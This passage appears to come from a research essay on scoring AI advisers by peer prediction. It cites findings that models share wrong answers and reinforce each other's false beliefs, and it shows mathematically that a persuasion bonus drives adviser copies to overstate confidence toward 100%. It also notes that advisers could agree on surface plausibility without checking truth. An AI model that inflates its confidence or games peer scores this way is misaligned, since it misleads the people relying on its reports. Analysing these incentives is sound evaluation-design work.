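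On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, the opposite of the surprisingly common answer was right 80% of the time. This is an extreme case, because the exam's creators screened out questions that leading models could answer. The rule depends on a minority that knows the truth and expects the majority to miss it, and few models are in that position on such questions.

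The pattern extends to ordinary questions. When several models got a question from a standard mathematics benchmark wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that when models were uncertain, they were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the truth. Peer scoring can therefore reward a model for predicting other models' answers even when it fails to identify the correct one.

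Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) audited nine errors from DeepSeek and eight from Claude Sonnet. All three further responses supported the wrong answer in four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Claude Sonnet cases.

A self-resolving market depends on later forecasters correcting the errors of earlier ones, but some models reinforce those errors instead. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) let groups of 12 agents see one another's beliefs about claims known to be false. Groups built on Qwen-7B and Gemma-4B ended with average beliefs of 73% and 79% in the false claims, while a Llama group ended at 14%.

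### Peer scores and the persuasion bonus

Peer scoring could reduce overstatement without correcting shared errors, since an adviser that honestly reports a mistaken belief isn't overstating its confidence. But it could reduce overstatement only if the advisers have no common reason to exaggerate.

Suppose two copies of an adviser see the same evidence, and each receives k times its stated probability, minus the squared gap between its report and the other's. If one states r, the other does best by stating r + k/2, so each keeps raising its report above the other's until both reach 100%, however small the bonus k. If each report were compared with the truth instead, the exaggeration would stop at k/2.

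Adding expert checks to this peer score works no better than using the checks alone. If experts settle a fraction *a* of the claims and the developer scores the rest against the other adviser's report, both advisers end up stating *p* + *k*/(2*a*). A single adviser would state the same if the developer scored only the checked claims.

Better-designed peer scores can face a similar problem. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) studies reviewers who may be tempted to make no effort. It compares random checks alone with random checks combined with peer prediction. Under conditions the paper describes as natural, random checks alone can make honest work each reviewer's best policy. They need no more ground truth to do this than the combination needs just to make honesty the equilibrium that reviewers prefer. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) calls this potentially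 a very strong objection because, in practice, there are often signals that every reviewer can notice without doing the work, such as the length of an essay. AI advisers reviewing an argument could agree on how plausible it sounds without checking whether it is true.
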